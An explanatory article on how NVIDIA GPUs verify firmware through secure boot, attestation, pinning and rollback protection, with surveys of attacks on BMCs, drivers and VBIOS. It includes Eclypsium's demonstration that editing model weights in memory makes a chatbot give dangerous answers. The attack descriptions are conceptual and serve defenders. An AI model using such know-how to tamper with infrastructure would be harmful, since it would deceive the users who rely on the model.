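# GPU firmware and accelerator attestation: signing, pinning and verifying the state of AI hardware

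## What code runs on an AI accelerator before the workload does?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Several layers of other code lie beneath every model on such a chip: firmware, which runs on the chip's own small processors; a driver, the host software through which the operating system controls the chip; and the code that starts and manages the server. Whoever controls those layers may be able to read the model and its users' data, or change what the model computes, without altering the model's files.

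Makers sign the code that runs before the workload so that the chip can reject forgeries. Many chips can also record which code they loaded and prove it to someone elsewhere. This is attestation, which NVIDIA describes as a cryptographic check of claims about hardware and software that lets one party trust another's equipment. Attestation is an important part of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Confidential computing began with CPUs. NVIDIA released the first commercial version for GPUs with its Hopper generation, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructs the design from patents, published driver code and experiments on an H100, a Hopper GPU. Much of the firmware is closed, so outside accounts of what each internal processor does still rest partly on inference.

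### From power-on to the first line of a program

Firmware, as the US standards agency NIST defines it, gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. A single AI server contains many pieces of firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* covers a server with eight GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. It lists separate firmware versions for the power supplies, network cards, drives and PCIe switches (PCIe connects the CPU to devices such as GPUs), among other parts. The tray that carries the GPUs has more firmware, for its own management controller, the switch chips that link the GPUs to each other, and several other parts.

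The baseboard management controller (BMC) runs first. It is a small separate computer that works even while the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators can use it to update firmware, change start-up settings and choose what the machine boots. The BMC runs independently of the server's operating system, and security software on the host often cannot observe it.

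When a server powers on, its CPU and GPUs start up separately. On a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, the first code to run is the boot ROM, a program permanently fixed in the silicon at manufacture. It starts the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which must approve the GPU's later firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP runs as soon as the GPU has power and finishes starting up before any driver loads. Some boards also carry an external security chip that checks the FSP's firmware.

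The GPU board also stores the VBIOS. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes it as a series of images in the GPU's ROM, which the GPU reads to start its internal microcontrollers. Despite its name, administrators can and do rewrite this ROM; only the boot ROM is permanent. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the VBIOS holds the program that checks and loads firmware for the chip's other processors after a reset, according to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP leads this process instead.

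Meanwhile the CPU runs the system BIOS, which starts the operating system, and the operating system loads the GPU's kernel driver. NVIDIA ships the driver's kernel modules in two forms, one with published source code and one without. Blackwell GPUs work only with the first, and so does confidential computing on any GPU generation.

The driver comes with firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initializes and manages the GPU. The board holds no permanent copy of the GSP's main program. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the program's files are stored on the host's disk, in a folder named after the driver version. At start-up, the driver points the FSP to the first file. The FSP checks that file's signature, and the code in it then checks and loads the rest. An operator who changes the driver version therefore usually changes the GPU firmware too, perhaps without meaning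 to.

A user's program can do work on the GPU only after these steps. Its calls pass through NVIDIA's CUDA libraries and then the kernel driver. A customer can rent a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU protects from the host's owner and software. The driver then runs inside the CVM, under the customer's control.

| Code | Where it sits | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boot ROM | In the silicon | Nobody, after manufacture |
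| VBIOS | Rewritable memory on the GPU board | A host administrator, or anyone with the BMC's credentials |
| GSP firmware | Files on disk, delivered with the driver | An administrator of the host, or of the CVM |
| Kernel driver | Disk of the host or CVM | The same administrator |
| System BIOS | Memory on the motherboard | A host administrator, or anyone with the BMC's credentials |
| Host operating system | The server's disk | A host administrator, or someone who controls how the machine boots |
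| BMC firmware | The BMC's own memory | Anyone with the BMC's credentials, or a host administrator |
| CUDA libraries and user's program | Disk or software container | The user |

"Replace" here means only that a person can write a new file or image. Whether the hardware will run it depends on signatures. A new image also doesn't take effect immediately. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* calls for a cold restart to activate GPU tray firmware, and for some security chips the operator has to cut the mains power. So a server can have one version in storage while it runs another.

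The GPU's behavior depends on its settings as well as its code. The FSP can change some settings without a firmware update, including whether confidential computing is on, and the GPU stores the choice for its next start.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file of any size. SHA-384, the function NVIDIA uses for the GSP's first firmware image, always produces 384 bits, usually written as 96 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so two files with matching hashes can be treated as identical. However, a hash does not identify the file's author, and an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash published beside it.

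A digital signature can show that firmware came from its maker. The maker creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It then uses the private key to compute a signature from the firmware's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it. When the driver hands the GSP's first image to the FSP, it also passes the hash, the signature and a public key. The chip needs an independent way to confirm that this public key belongs to NVIDIA, because a forger could supply their own key and a matching signature.

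A certificate addresses the same difficulty for people and software outside the chip. It is a statement, signed with somebody else's key, that a certain key belongs to a certain device or organization. The signing key may need a certificate too, forming a chain. For an H100, Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates, from the key that signs the GPU's reports up to NVIDIA's root certificate.

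The certificate chain ends at a root certificate that NVIDIA signs with the root's own key. That signature doesn't prove that the certificate is genuine, so whoever checks the chain must already hold a trustworthy copy. NVIDIA's checking software discards the root certificate that arrives with the others and uses a local one, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false chain that looked complete. A key or certificate stored for this purpose is called a trust anchor.

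The device has its own root of trust, a component that is assumed to be correct and from which every later check starts. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, this is the FSP with its boot ROM. The boot ROM cannot be changed, which protects it from attackers but also prevents the maker from fixing a mistake in it with an update.

### Signing, measuring, attesting and pinning

Four different acts use these tools, and people often confuse them.

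The manufacturer signs each release once, which ties the code to its author. A device performs a secure boot when it checks each boot stage's signature before running that stage.

The device measures its code at every start. Each stage computes the hash of the next and records it for later comparison. It must do this before the next stage runs, because code that was already running could falsify its own record. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives the example of a BIOS in read-only memory that measures a bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel. Measuring code does not block it, so a device can accurately measure malicious code and then run it.

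In attestation, the device sends its recorded measurements to another party. It signs them with a key that only it holds, together with a nonce, a random number from the other party's request, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurements may date from the last start-up, perhaps weeks earlier.

Pinning is a decision by the operator or customer to accept only named versions of firmware and drivers, rather than anything the maker has ever signed.

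In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that a misconfigured VBIOS in its Hopper and Blackwell servers could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as 1.7.1 and earlier for Hopper, and 1.2.0 and earlier for Blackwell. According to the entry, the flaw has a moderate severity score of 4.2 out of 10, requires local access to exploit, and could lead to denial of service.

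Suppose a Hopper server still runs VBIOS version 1.7.1. NVIDIA signed that version, and the later discovery of a flaw does not invalidate the signature. Unless the GPU has rollback protection that blocks this older signed version, it will start the image, measure it correctly and report the measurement accurately. The checking software then reads the VBIOS version from the report and fetches NVIDIA's list of expected measurements *for that version*, as Gu and colleagues describe. The measurements match, so the server passes despite the known flaw, unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the list or someone has added a rule against the version.

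This accurate report leads to a refusal only if the pinned list omits the old version. Drawing up that list requires translating between two numbering schemes. The version numbers in the vulnerability entry resemble those of NVIDIA's firmware packages, but the VBIOS inside a package is numbered differently. In the update guide for the B200 server, for instance, GPU package 1.5.10 goes with VBIOS 97.00.FA.00.09.

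### Who checks whom

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as an informational architecture rather than a binding standard. Its three main roles are the attester, the device that produces signed evidence about itself; the verifier, which compares that evidence with expected values under a policy; and the relying party, which acts on the verifier's result.

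One of the document's examples is protecting a machine learning model. A company stores its encrypted model on a device that it does not control. The device, as attester, sends evidence about its protected environment, and if the evidence passes, the company's server, as relying party, releases the decryption key. The server treats the device as unacceptable until it has a satisfactory result, so a missing result counts as a failure.

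The result commonly reaches the relying party in one of two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains the result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back. The verifier and the relying party each have a policy, and an operator can put a pinned list in either.

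Birkholz and colleagues also define two supporting roles. An endorser vouches that a device can produce trustworthy evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. For an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA fills both roles through its certificates and published lists of expected measurements. A customer who also uses NVIDIA's online verifier relies on one company for the chip, the firmware, the expected values and the verdict. The architecture allows one company to hold all these roles, and this may be a reasonable choice, but it leaves the customer without an independent assessment of the GPU. If the customer runs the verifier locally, NVIDIA no longer issues the verdict but still supplies the chip, the firmware and the expected values.

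A server also contains more than one attester. Birkholz and colleagues call equipment a composite device when its trustworthiness depends on several parts, each with its own evidence. A GPU's report covers that GPU's firmware and driver, but not the BMC, the network cards or the system BIOS on the same machine. An operator who wants assurance about those has to get it separately.

### The adversaries

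How much protection any of this provides depends on the attacker. Four kinds of attacker matter for AI hardware, and one person may fit more than one kind.

The remote intruder has broken in over a network and gained administrator rights on the host. They can replace the driver and the GSP files and start a firmware update from the operating system, but cannot touch the hardware. Signature checks limit them to genuine NVIDIA firmware, which makes old versions with flaws attractive. Compromising the BMC can give the intruder much more access. NVIDIA's own security researchers examined a widely used BMC firmware package, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. From the BMC, they reached the host's operating system without any of its user credentials and could disable the host's secure boot. NVIDIA worked on patches with the firmware's vendor, American Megatrends, and advises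 operators to keep BMCs on isolated networks, update them promptly and log their activity.

The malicious host operator runs the machine legitimately, for example as an employee of a cloud provider. Confidential computing exists largely to protect customers from this adversary. Gu and colleagues assume that the operator controls the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the BMC. The operator may also rewrite the VBIOS, move GPUs from one CVM to another, and read or alter the traffic between CPU and GPU. The customer's data should stay secret and intact despite this. Availability is not protected, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

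Suppliers and handlers have access to the equipment before its user does. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a NIST guide, lists counterfeiting, tampering, theft and the insertion of unexpected hardware or software among the risks, and notes that buyers typically accept delivered devices without any technical check for changes. In the guide's remedy, the vendor stores a record in each device and the buyer compares it with the actual components. This is weaker against wrongdoing at the maker. Someone who steals attestation keys at the factory can forge evidence, and malicious firmware signed by the maker passes every signature check, because the checks rely on the maker's honesty.

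Someone with physical access can open the server, remove a GPU or attach equipment to its connections. NVIDIA's design covers part of this threat by treating the PCIe connection as hostile and encrypting the data that crosses it. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

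## What can go wrong when firmware or drivers are altered or out of date?

An attacker can compromise the firmware or drivers a model runs on by replacing them with their own code, or by exploiting a flaw in the genuine code that the operator hasn't fixed. Signature checks make replacement difficult on an NVIDIA GPU, but they don't stop an attacker from exploiting flaws in genuine code.

### What an attacker gains from each layer

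Attackers can reach the model most directly through the driver and the host operating system. Companies often encrypt stored weights (the numbers a model learned in training), but a GPU can calculate only with decrypted ones. On an ordinary server, an intruder with administrator rights can therefore copy the weights, users' questions and the model's answers from memory while the model runs. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, calls the host machine the easiest target.

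GPU confidential computing (CC mode) largely closes this route by blocking the host's access to protected GPU memory. But a flaw in the driver inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) still exposes anything that driver can access, so the customer has to keep the driver up to date.

Someone who can write to the model's memory can also change its answers. This may be worse than theft for the people who rely on the model, because it still appears to work normally.

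An attacker who gets into the BMC can control the whole server. *Lights Out*, Moore's 2026 presentation of research by the security company runZero, reports that someone with a single BMC login can change firmware and start-up settings and use the server's keyboard, screen, power switch and text console. They can then start the machine from their own disk image and reach the driver and the model.

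An intruder can also keep control of the BMC after the server is cleaned up. The usual remedy for a compromised server is to reinstall the operating system, which overwrites the host's disk. The BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in separate flash memory, so neither reinstalling the system nor replacing the disk removes the intruder. Even a firmware update may not remove the intruder, because the BMC itself reports which version it is running, and malicious code there can report a false one.

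This matters especially where successive customers rent the same whole server. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* refers to the company's 2019 Cloudborne research, which showed that a malicious change to a BMC could survive both a reinstallation and a change of tenant.

Disabling a machine takes less skill than stealing data from it. An intruder in the BMC can cut the power, and a damaged firmware image can stop a board from starting.

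| Layer | What control of it could allow | Does it survive reinstalling the operating system? |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and driver | Copying or changing the model in memory, unless CC mode blocks the host | No |
| GSP firmware | Reading or changing GPU memory from inside the chip | No, its files are on the disk |
| VBIOS | Changing how the GPU starts, or stopping it from starting | Yes |
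| System BIOS | Running code before the operating system, or switching off secure boot | Yes |
| BMC | Operating the server remotely and changing its firmware | Yes |

In the GSP firmware and VBIOS rows, the middle column describes what an attacker could do after getting past NVIDIA's signature checks or finding a serious flaw in signed code. Researchers or criminals have already done much of what the other rows describe.

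### Changing a model after its files have passed the check

On October 29, 2026, the firmware security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a study of how an attacker could change a model's answers through the machine that runs it. NVIDIA worked with the company on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Lyngaas (2026) had exclusive access to the findings and made them public through CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*.

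The researchers' attack on an NVIDIA computing platform required considerable prior access. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN story, the attacker must first control either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. Certain protective settings on the server must also be off. An attacker on the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

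The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes the two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In the first, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the second, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. That time presumably excludes gaining control of the BMC or DPU, which could take much longer.

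Both demonstrations exploit the difference between a model's files and the copy in use. An operator may check that the hash of a weights file matches the developer's published value, then load the model into GPU memory. If someone edits the copy in memory, the file stays the same, so repeating the check still gives the right hash. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls this an "integrity gap". The gap also affects system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a task).

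Restarting the model would reload the correct weights. But an attacker who still controlled the BMC or the DPU could repeat the change, so the operator would have to clean those devices first. The GPU's attestation report wouldn't show the edit, because it doesn't cover the model's weights.

Geller also quotes a warning from Eclypsium's report that a subtle change could lead a model that writes software to choose an unsafe software component or weaken certificate validation, the check that a program is communicating with the right party. This is a hypothetical scenario, unlike the two demonstrations. It would matter more than one bad answer because the flaw would remain in the finished program after the operator had repaired the model.

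NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block these routes. This is compatible with the study, which assumed the protections were off. Eclypsium says the value of security controls depends on how operators configure and use them, so the disagreement is mostly about how many real servers have the right settings.

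One protection is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that limits which parts of memory an attached device can reach, but it isn't always on. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report on memory bit-flip attacks that work only when the IOMMU is disabled, which is the default BIOS setting according to the report. Operators therefore may not be able to assume the protection is on, although the default setting doesn't show how AI data centers configure their servers.

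Two independent hardware security experts reviewed Eclypsium's findings at CNN's request and judged them credible and worth taking seriously. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The company says the problem is not unique to NVIDIA's hardware, and that China, Russia and the United States could use such methods against chosen users.

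Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a platform that checks NVIDIA GPUs, AI servers and BMCs for flaws and tampering. It also has a tie to NVIDIA that predates the study, having announced in December 2025 that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's program for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). Neither fact makes the demonstrations wrong, and the outside reviewers' opinion counts in their favor. The demonstrations show what an attacker can do from a compromised BMC or DPU on a badly configured server, but not how often attackers get that far.

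### Flaws in management controllers

Research on BMCs suggests that attackers can often meet the first of Eclypsium's conditions. In work that Moore dates to 2023, NVIDIA's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities that covered almost every stage of an attack. One let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in. Others exposed the complete list of users and passwords, which the BMC encrypted with keys it stored alongside them.

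The firmware also lacked several standard defenses that modern operating systems use to make bugs harder to exploit, and the researchers judged that this made their work significantly easier. They disabled the host's secure boot by writing directly to the flash memory that holds its start-up settings.

Many server makers use this firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), so a flaw in it can appear in servers of many brands. An AMI patch takes effect on a server only after the server's maker has built it into an update and the operator has installed that update.

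Three years later, runZero examined a much wider range of products. It collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws, nine critical and 14 high severity, and presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The affected vendors include HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

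Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login, so only insiders and intruders who have already stolen a password can use them. The most dangerous are four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give an attacker administrator rights without a login. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described critical flaws of this kind in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system.

To estimate how many machines these flaws expose, runZero scanned the public internet and examined a sample of devices inside company networks. Most of the devices were BMCs, and the rest included remote consoles and power controllers.

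| Devices | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Attackable without a login through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Attackable without a login once the new flaws count too | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Give a password hash to anyone who asks | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The internet percentages are probably too low because Moore's total includes about 28,000 machines that answered but that he did not test. They looked like honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. Without them, the share of internet devices that an attacker could enter without a login rises from 23% to almost 30%, about the same as inside companies. TechRadar reports slightly different device counts, with 86,000 exposed BMCs on the internet and 120,000 devices on internal networks.

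The last row of the table concerns a weakness in IPMI, a long-established protocol for managing servers remotely, that researchers published in 2013. IPMI requires the BMC to send a value derived from the user's password before the user has proved who they are. An attacker can collect that value and try to guess the password on their own computer, where nothing limits the number of attempts. No patch can fix this without breaking the standard. Operators can turn the protocol off or keep it on a network that outsiders can't reach.

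None of these counts separates AI servers from others, so they don't show what share of GPU machines is exposed. The research does cover NVIDIA products, though. Moore lists NVIDIA and the operators of very large data centers among the companies that build on OpenBMC. The researchers also tried to get from a first connection to full control on products including BlueField-3, an NVIDIA DPU. Eclypsium's attack starts from this kind of device.

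Moore also reports that chains of flaws often gave attackers full control of the BMC's operating system, but that replacing its firmware was harder, and reaching the host's memory was harder still. The researchers confirmed their results on nine physical servers from two vendors, and relied on firmware analysis and emulation for most of the rest. Signature checks on BMC firmware are one obstacle for attackers, although those on some Supermicro boards have failed.

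### Why the exact version matters

Nearly all of these flaws affect only some versions, and the same is true of flaws in the VBIOS, such as CVE-2025-23301 and the earlier CVE-2024-0141. The earlier flaw affected NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper systems. According to NVIDIA's bulletin, someone with a tenant's access to the GPU could put it into a bad state and cause a denial of service. Any paying customer of a cloud provider might have that access, so the risk isn't limited to the provider's own administrators. An inventory that records only "H100, firmware signed by NVIDIA" can't be used to distinguish a vulnerable server from a repaired one.

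Driver versions are harder to compare because NVIDIA maintains several branches at once. Its driver bulletins list the first fixed release in each branch. A late release of an older branch may contain a fix that an early release of a newer branch lacks, so a single minimum version number for all branches can accept a vulnerable driver. The operator has to compare the driver's full version number with the bulletin's entry for that branch.

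A firmware version can become unsafe without any change to the server. In December 2026, Google and Anthropic said that their AI models had independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the standard on which modern system BIOSes are built. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the 18-year-old flaw can be used to bypass secure boot and that vendors were still releasing firmware updates. Even a careful operator's list of approved BIOS versions could have included affected versions since it was created.

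AI tools may make such surprises more common. The runZero team used language models heavily, processing 38 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a single month. The researchers still recorded 396 failed experiments on the way to 123 confirmed flaws, so the work was not automatic. But if a small team can now examine the firmware of 40 vendors, attackers can do the same, and operators will have less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

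### Attacks seen in the wild

Eclypsium's altered models and the exploits by NVIDIA and runZero are demonstrations by researchers, but criminals have attacked BMCs too. Moore's history of the subject includes JungleSec, ransomware that got into servers through their BMCs in 2018. It also includes a flaw in iLO, HPE's version of the BMC, that became the most exploited iLO bug.

The clearest case of persistence is iLOBleed, malware that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in HPE servers in 2021 and that had been present since about 2020. It stayed in the BMC when administrators reinstalled the operating system. When they tried to update the firmware, it faked the installation and kept the old version, so an administrator who trusted the version number on the screen would have believed the server was clean. It could also erase the host's disks on command.

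In June 2025 CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, the first BMC flaw on that list. The flaw affects MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, and has the maximum severity score of 10. The US government first warned about the design of IPMI in 2013, and in 2023 it ordered federal agencies to take exposed management interfaces off the internet within 14 days of finding them.

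As of early December 2026, no attack on GPU firmware in the wild is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since few operators inspect that firmware and iLOBleed went unnoticed for about a year in a far more familiar device. An intruder who wants a model's weights can usually reach them through the host or the BMC, and so has little reason to try to defeat NVIDIA's signature checks first.

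## How does a GPU refuse firmware that its maker did not sign?

An NVIDIA GPU refuses unsigned firmware through secure boot, which begins with code built into the silicon. If a piece of firmware has a wrong signature, the GPU doesn't run it and normally stays unusable until someone supplies a genuine copy.

NVIDIA first enforced signatures on its graphics cards' firmware with the GeForce 900 series, in response to fraud. Around 2010, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*, fraudsters were loading the wrong firmware onto cards to cheat the gamers who bought them.

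### The Ampere chain

NVIDIA's chips contain several small processors called Falcon cores. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes them as microcontrollers for security, initialization and power management. The two most important in the Ampere start-up are the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2, a security processor.

Code on a Falcon core runs in one of three modes: non-secure, light secure or heavy secure. Heavy-secure code can reach almost everything on the chip. According to *Document basics of the Falcon*, a draft of the kernel documentation, the hardware checks the signature on this code, so an attacker cannot get around the check by replacing earlier software.

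FWSEC, the VBIOS program that checks firmware after a reset, runs in heavy-secure mode and finishes before the driver loads. The driver then runs FWSEC again to set aside a write-protected region of GPU memory, which only heavy-secure code can use.

Next, the driver loads a program called Booter onto SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter's signature and runs it in heavy-secure mode. Booter then checks the GSP's main program and starts it in light-secure mode. Hubbard notes in *Add FSP Chain of Trust boot path*, a proposed change to the Linux driver, that Turing and Ada, the generations before and after Ampere in NVIDIA's graphics line, also load Booter through SEC2.

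This arrangement is complicated because the driver has to extract code from the VBIOS, manage two processors and run several programs in the right order. A serious flaw in any of the heavy-secure programs could give an attacker control of most of the chip.

### The Hopper and Blackwell chain

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) instead of Booter. The start-up runs as follows, according to the Linux kernel documentation and the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues:

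1. The FSP completes its own secure boot while the driver waits.
2. The driver takes two GSP images from the files on disk and puts them in ordinary system memory. The first is a small loader, the FMC, and the second is the GSP's main program.
3. The driver sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message. It contains the address of the first image, the material for checking that image and the address of some start-up settings.
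4. The FSP copies the first image, checks its signature and starts it.
5. The first image reserves GPU memory, copies the main program into it, checks that program and starts it on the GSP.
6. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

The copying in steps 4 and 5 matters because the driver puts the images in memory that the host can change at any moment. If the FSP checked an image there and fetched it afterwards, an attacker could swap the image in between. The FSP and the first image prevent this by copying the code before they check it. *FAARM* (2025), a proposal for protecting Arm's Mali GPUs, aims to close this kind of gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in a company white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset.

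### What the message contains

The checking material consists of a 48-byte SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key and an RSA-3K signature. The key and the signature can each take up to 384 bytes, or 3,072 bits, which is why they are called "3K".

RSA is a signature method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The public key consists of a number *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, and a smaller number *e*. To sign an image, NVIDIA turns its hash into a padded number *m* and computes

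*s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*

where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The chip computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and accepts the signature *s* only if the result is *m*. Anyone who could factor *n* could work out *d* and sign whatever they liked, but no ordinary computer can factor a number this long in a practical time.

This arithmetic proves only that the signature matches the public key in the message. According to the kernel documentation, the FSP checks the signature against "the provided public key and hash". The driver provides both. *Add FMC signature extraction* (Courbot, 2026), a patch under discussion, shows that the driver reads the hash, key and signature from the same firmware file. A forger who replaced that file could make all three agree.

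The FSP must therefore compare the key with something the driver can't change. Chip makers commonly store a hash of their public key in the boot ROM or in fuses, tiny links in the silicon that can't be restored once burned. The chip hashes the key it receives and rejects the key if the hashes differ. A hash needs much less permanent storage than the whole key.

NVIDIA probably does something similar, but its public documents don't quite confirm it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the on-die root of trust verifies a key fused onto the GPU to establish both the GPU's identity and the trustworthiness of its firmware. The key they mean could be the GPU's own attestation key or NVIDIA's signing key. It is still reasonable to infer that NVIDIA makes the comparison, because the signature check wouldn't stop anyone without it.

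### A second check on some boards

The separate security chip on some boards is called an external root of trust. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. An NVIDIA engineer explained its role on NVIDIA's developer forum.

The external chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's boot ROM then checks again. The external chip also controls the board's flash memory and any updates to it, so it can stop a bad image from being stored or run. It can report on itself and the flash contents without going through the host. According to NVIDIA, the certificates for those reports all lead back to an NVIDIA root, and customers can't substitute their own.

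The engineer considers this chip the real root of trust because everything else starts after it, while the kernel documentation calls the FSP the "internal" root of trust. Both descriptions fit a board that has the two chips. On a board without the external chip, only the boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware.

The external chip doesn't cover the GSP's images, though, because they come from the host's disk and never pass through the board's flash. The FSP alone has to detect a forged image.

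### What SEC2 does now

Public accounts differ on the role of SEC2 in Hopper and Blackwell. The kernel documentation says that SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP, while NVIDIA's forum reply gives the chain as external chip, FSP, GSP, SEC2. Both can be correct if the GSP starts before SEC2.

Gu and colleagues found evidence that SEC2 has a larger role. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the part that switches on confidential computing and produces attestation reports, whereas an NVIDIA conference talk attributed both functions to the FSP. The researchers' reading of the driver code also suggests that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can start the GSP much as the FSP does. If this applies to every Blackwell chip, it contradicts the kernel documentation.

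NVIDIA may use the FSP on some Blackwell chips and SEC2 on others. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a small NVIDIA desktop machine reports a GSP failure and attributes it to a timeout in SEC2's secure boot. The machine's GB10 chip belongs to the Blackwell family but is not a data center GPU. A difference between chips would reconcile the accounts, but one customer's diagnosis of a broken machine is thin evidence for it.

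NVIDIA is unlikely to settle the matter soon. When a developer asked in *About CE and SEC2* how the part works, the company replied that these were internal names for pieces of silicon and that it did not document them further. Gu and colleagues think the division of labor makes no difference to security, because customers have to trust both processors anyway. It matters more to someone investigating a flaw in one processor, who needs to know what that processor controls.

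### Changing one byte

If an intruder with administrator rights changes one byte of the first GSP image on a Hopper server's disk, the driver still copies the altered image into memory at the next start and sends the usual message. But the image's hash no longer matches the one NVIDIA signed, so the FSP refuses to start it.

An intruder who altered the firmware could put the new hash in the file, but the old signature wouldn't match it. If they signed the new hash with their own key, that key wouldn't match the value stored in the chip. To get past these checks, they would need NVIDIA's private key or a flaw in the code that does the checking.

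The result depends on where the changed byte is.

| Changed code | What should reject it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware on the board | The external chip, if there is one, or the FSP's boot ROM | The FSP never becomes ready and the driver can't start the GPU |
| First GSP image | The FSP | The FSP returns an error and the GSP doesn't start |
| GSP main program | The first GSP image | The GSP doesn't start |
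| Kernel driver | The host's operating system, if it accepts only signed drivers | The driver doesn't load, but the GPU itself makes no check |

The driver is the weak entry in this table because the FSP checks what the driver delivers but not the driver itself. An intruder can therefore run an altered driver with genuine GPU firmware. The operating system's secure boot is meant to stop this, but an administrator may be able to turn it off.

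An operator may also struggle to recognize a rejected image, because a failed start is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack. In *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user's log contained the line "FSP boot cmds failed. RM cannot boot." A respondent attributed the failure to an outdated VBIOS that didn't recognize the driver's commands, and told the user to update it.

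### Rollback protection

A genuine old image passes all these checks, because NVIDIA signed it. Rollback protection deals with this by giving each release a security version number that can only go up. The device stores the lowest number it will accept and refuses any image with a lower one, even if the signature is valid.

Makers often store the minimum version in fuses, since an attacker can't restore a burned one. But once a new release raises the minimum, the operator can't return to the old release, even if the new one has a serious bug. Chips also have a limited number of fuses, so a maker has reason to raise the minimum only for important security fixes.

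NVIDIA has published little about its own protection against rollback. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell is meant to resist, but they don't describe a mechanism. The Linux kernel documentation shows that the FWSEC image on Ampere carries several RSA-3K signatures and a field for signature versions. The documentation doesn't give the purpose of this layout, but it would suit a chip that reads a version number from its fuses and accepts only the matching signature.

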